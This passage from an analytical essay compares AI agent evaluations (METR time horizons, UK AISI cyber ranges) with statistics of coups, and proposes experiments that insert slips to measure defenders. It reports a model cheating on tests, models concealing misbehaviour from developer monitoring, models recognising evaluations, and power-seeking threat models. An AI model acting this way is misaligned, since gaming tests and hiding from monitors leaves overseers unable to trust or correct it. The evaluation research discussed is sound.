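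The evidence that hazards rise is weaker than the proof. When Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed human workers, none of the ten leading models in the newer release had an interval entirely below 2. If runs of the same task resemble each other for other reasons, such as a fault in shared equipment, that makes double successes more common and the hazard wrongly seem to rise. Zhao's test for this had little statistical power.

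The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are harder in ways that human time doesn't capture, the results could look the same even if the hazard doesn't rise within a task. To separate these explanations, Zhao recommends testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

Ord therefore changed his mind more than the evidence justified. A falling curve still helps predict how an agent will do on a task drawn at random from METR's collection, but it does not show that an agent halfway through a long plan is less likely to make an error than when it started.

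Coup records have a similar problem. Tsiatis proved that a tally of causes is compatible with many relationships between error and opposition, and Zhao shows that a success curve is compatible with many hazards. In both cases, each unit in the data contributes a single outcome. An agent can repeat a task under the same conditions, but plotters can't repeat a coup that way. Before a second attempt against the same president, for example, he may have replaced his guard commander.

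Repetition alone does not solve the problem of competing risks, however. To find out how many runs would have failed later anyway, researchers have to correct the error and let the run continue. Wang and colleagues instead judged from the logs that restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, and they acknowledge that they did not measure this.

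### When cheating counts as failure

The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. On METR's usual test set-up, the model had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had evaluated. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

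| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model doing the same tasks. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

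The three methods of scoring cheating correspond to the three assumptions about coups that failed through error. Counting cheating as failure gives the same result as assuming the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes it could have solved them all. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes they would have gone about as well as others of similar length, which is the independence assumption. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

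Which of these methods is right depends on the purpose. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about AI systems seizing power has more reason to count it as success, because a system that wanted power would not be bound by the rules of a test. But counting it as success would overstate the danger if the model succeeded only because the test had flaws that a real government's systems lack.

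It also matters who can approve the text, as it does with official accounts of coups. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post because OpenAI had shared confidential information with METR. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The missing defender

METR's tasks have no defender. Ord notes that METR's researchers acknowledged the lack of interaction with other agents as a limitation of their original study. A slip can still ruin the work, but nobody is there to notice and exploit it. Such measurements come closest to the slip model with a very weak government.

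Tests of computer attacks might seem more relevant, because an attack has a victim. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far AI models get in attacking them. The Decoder reports that one range has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six of ten.

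If the 32 steps were independent and every error fatal, these results would imply success rates of 96.3% and 98.4% per step. Reducing the error rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double the success rate of the whole attack. Ten attempts is a small sample, though. If the two versions were equally capable, each succeeding about half the time, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time.

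AISI warned in its report on Mythos Preview that its ranges were easier targets than many real networks. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems to which the attacker already had access. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) had already criticised older tests for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described plans for ranges with defensive tools.

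In the slip model, a 60% success rate means an average of about 0.5 fatal slips per attempt. If a defender made each slip three times as likely to be fatal and changed nothing else, the success rate would fall to 22%. With the tenfold difference from the earlier invented example, it would fall to 0.6%. The measured rate is compatible with either, because AISI's test did not record what a defender would have done about the alerts.

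The lack of a penalty could also make a model look more error-prone than it is. An agent that loses nothing by setting off an alarm has no reason to avoid one, and it might act more carefully if alarms had consequences. A defender would then both raise *q* and lower *m*, the average number of slips. The 60% could also underestimate what the model can do because AISI limited each attempt to a fixed amount of computing and expected better results with more.

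Incidents outside formal tests do involve a defender of a kind, since the developer is watching. METR's post mentions incidents that OpenAI found while monitoring internal use of its models. In some of them, a model tried to conceal its misbehaviour. They were not takeover attempts, and METR regards systematic power-seeking as a more worrying tendency. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR does not explain how each incident ended, so its post is evidence about detection but not about whether OpenAI could have stopped a more determined system.

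The record of AI incidents, like the record of conspiracies, includes only those that somebody discovered. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that models misbehave less or that monitoring detects less of their misbehavior.

### Measuring slips and their fatality separately

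A success rate measures only the product *mq*. To estimate *m* and *q* separately, evaluators would have to define a slip before seeing any results and record slips in successful runs as well as failed ones. They would also have to vary the defender while keeping the agent and the task the same.

A count of slips does not show how dangerous each one was, because runs with many slips may also have the hardest tasks. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting slips into randomly chosen runs. If an inserted slip has a probability *q* of being fatal, adding one to a run multiplies its chance of success by 1 − *q*.

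| | No defender | Active defender |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 20% |
| Success rate with one inserted slip | 57% | 16% |
| Chance that a slip is fatal, *q* | 1 − 57/60 = 5% | 1 − 16/20 = 20% |
| Average number of slips, *m* | 10 | 8 |

The last row comes from solving the formula for success, e^(−*mq*), for *m* once *q* is known. In this example, the defender makes each slip four times as dangerous, and the agent responds by making about a fifth fewer slips. The first row alone would show that the defender mattered but not how.

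To detect a drop from 60% to 57% with the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level), such an experiment would need about 4,200 runs with the inserted slip and as many without it. Inserting five slips in each run would reduce this to about 200 of each, if the slips did not make one another worse. Software that runs unattended could complete either number, but human defenders would make every run slow and expensive.

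The evaluation would also need repeated runs of the same task at several lengths, to show whether errors become more dangerous as a plan goes on. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how to score cheating and how to record runs that end because the test equipment fails. They would also have to let agents recover from errors the researchers insert, and record how often they recover, because a defender that reacts quickly may do most of its damage by leaving no time to fix errors.

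Errors inserted into an agent's log may differ from the ones agents make themselves. An agent may notice a crude inserted error more easily than a mistaken belief it has held since the start. It may also behave differently if it knows it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and a model that recognises a simulated defender might take more or less care than usual.
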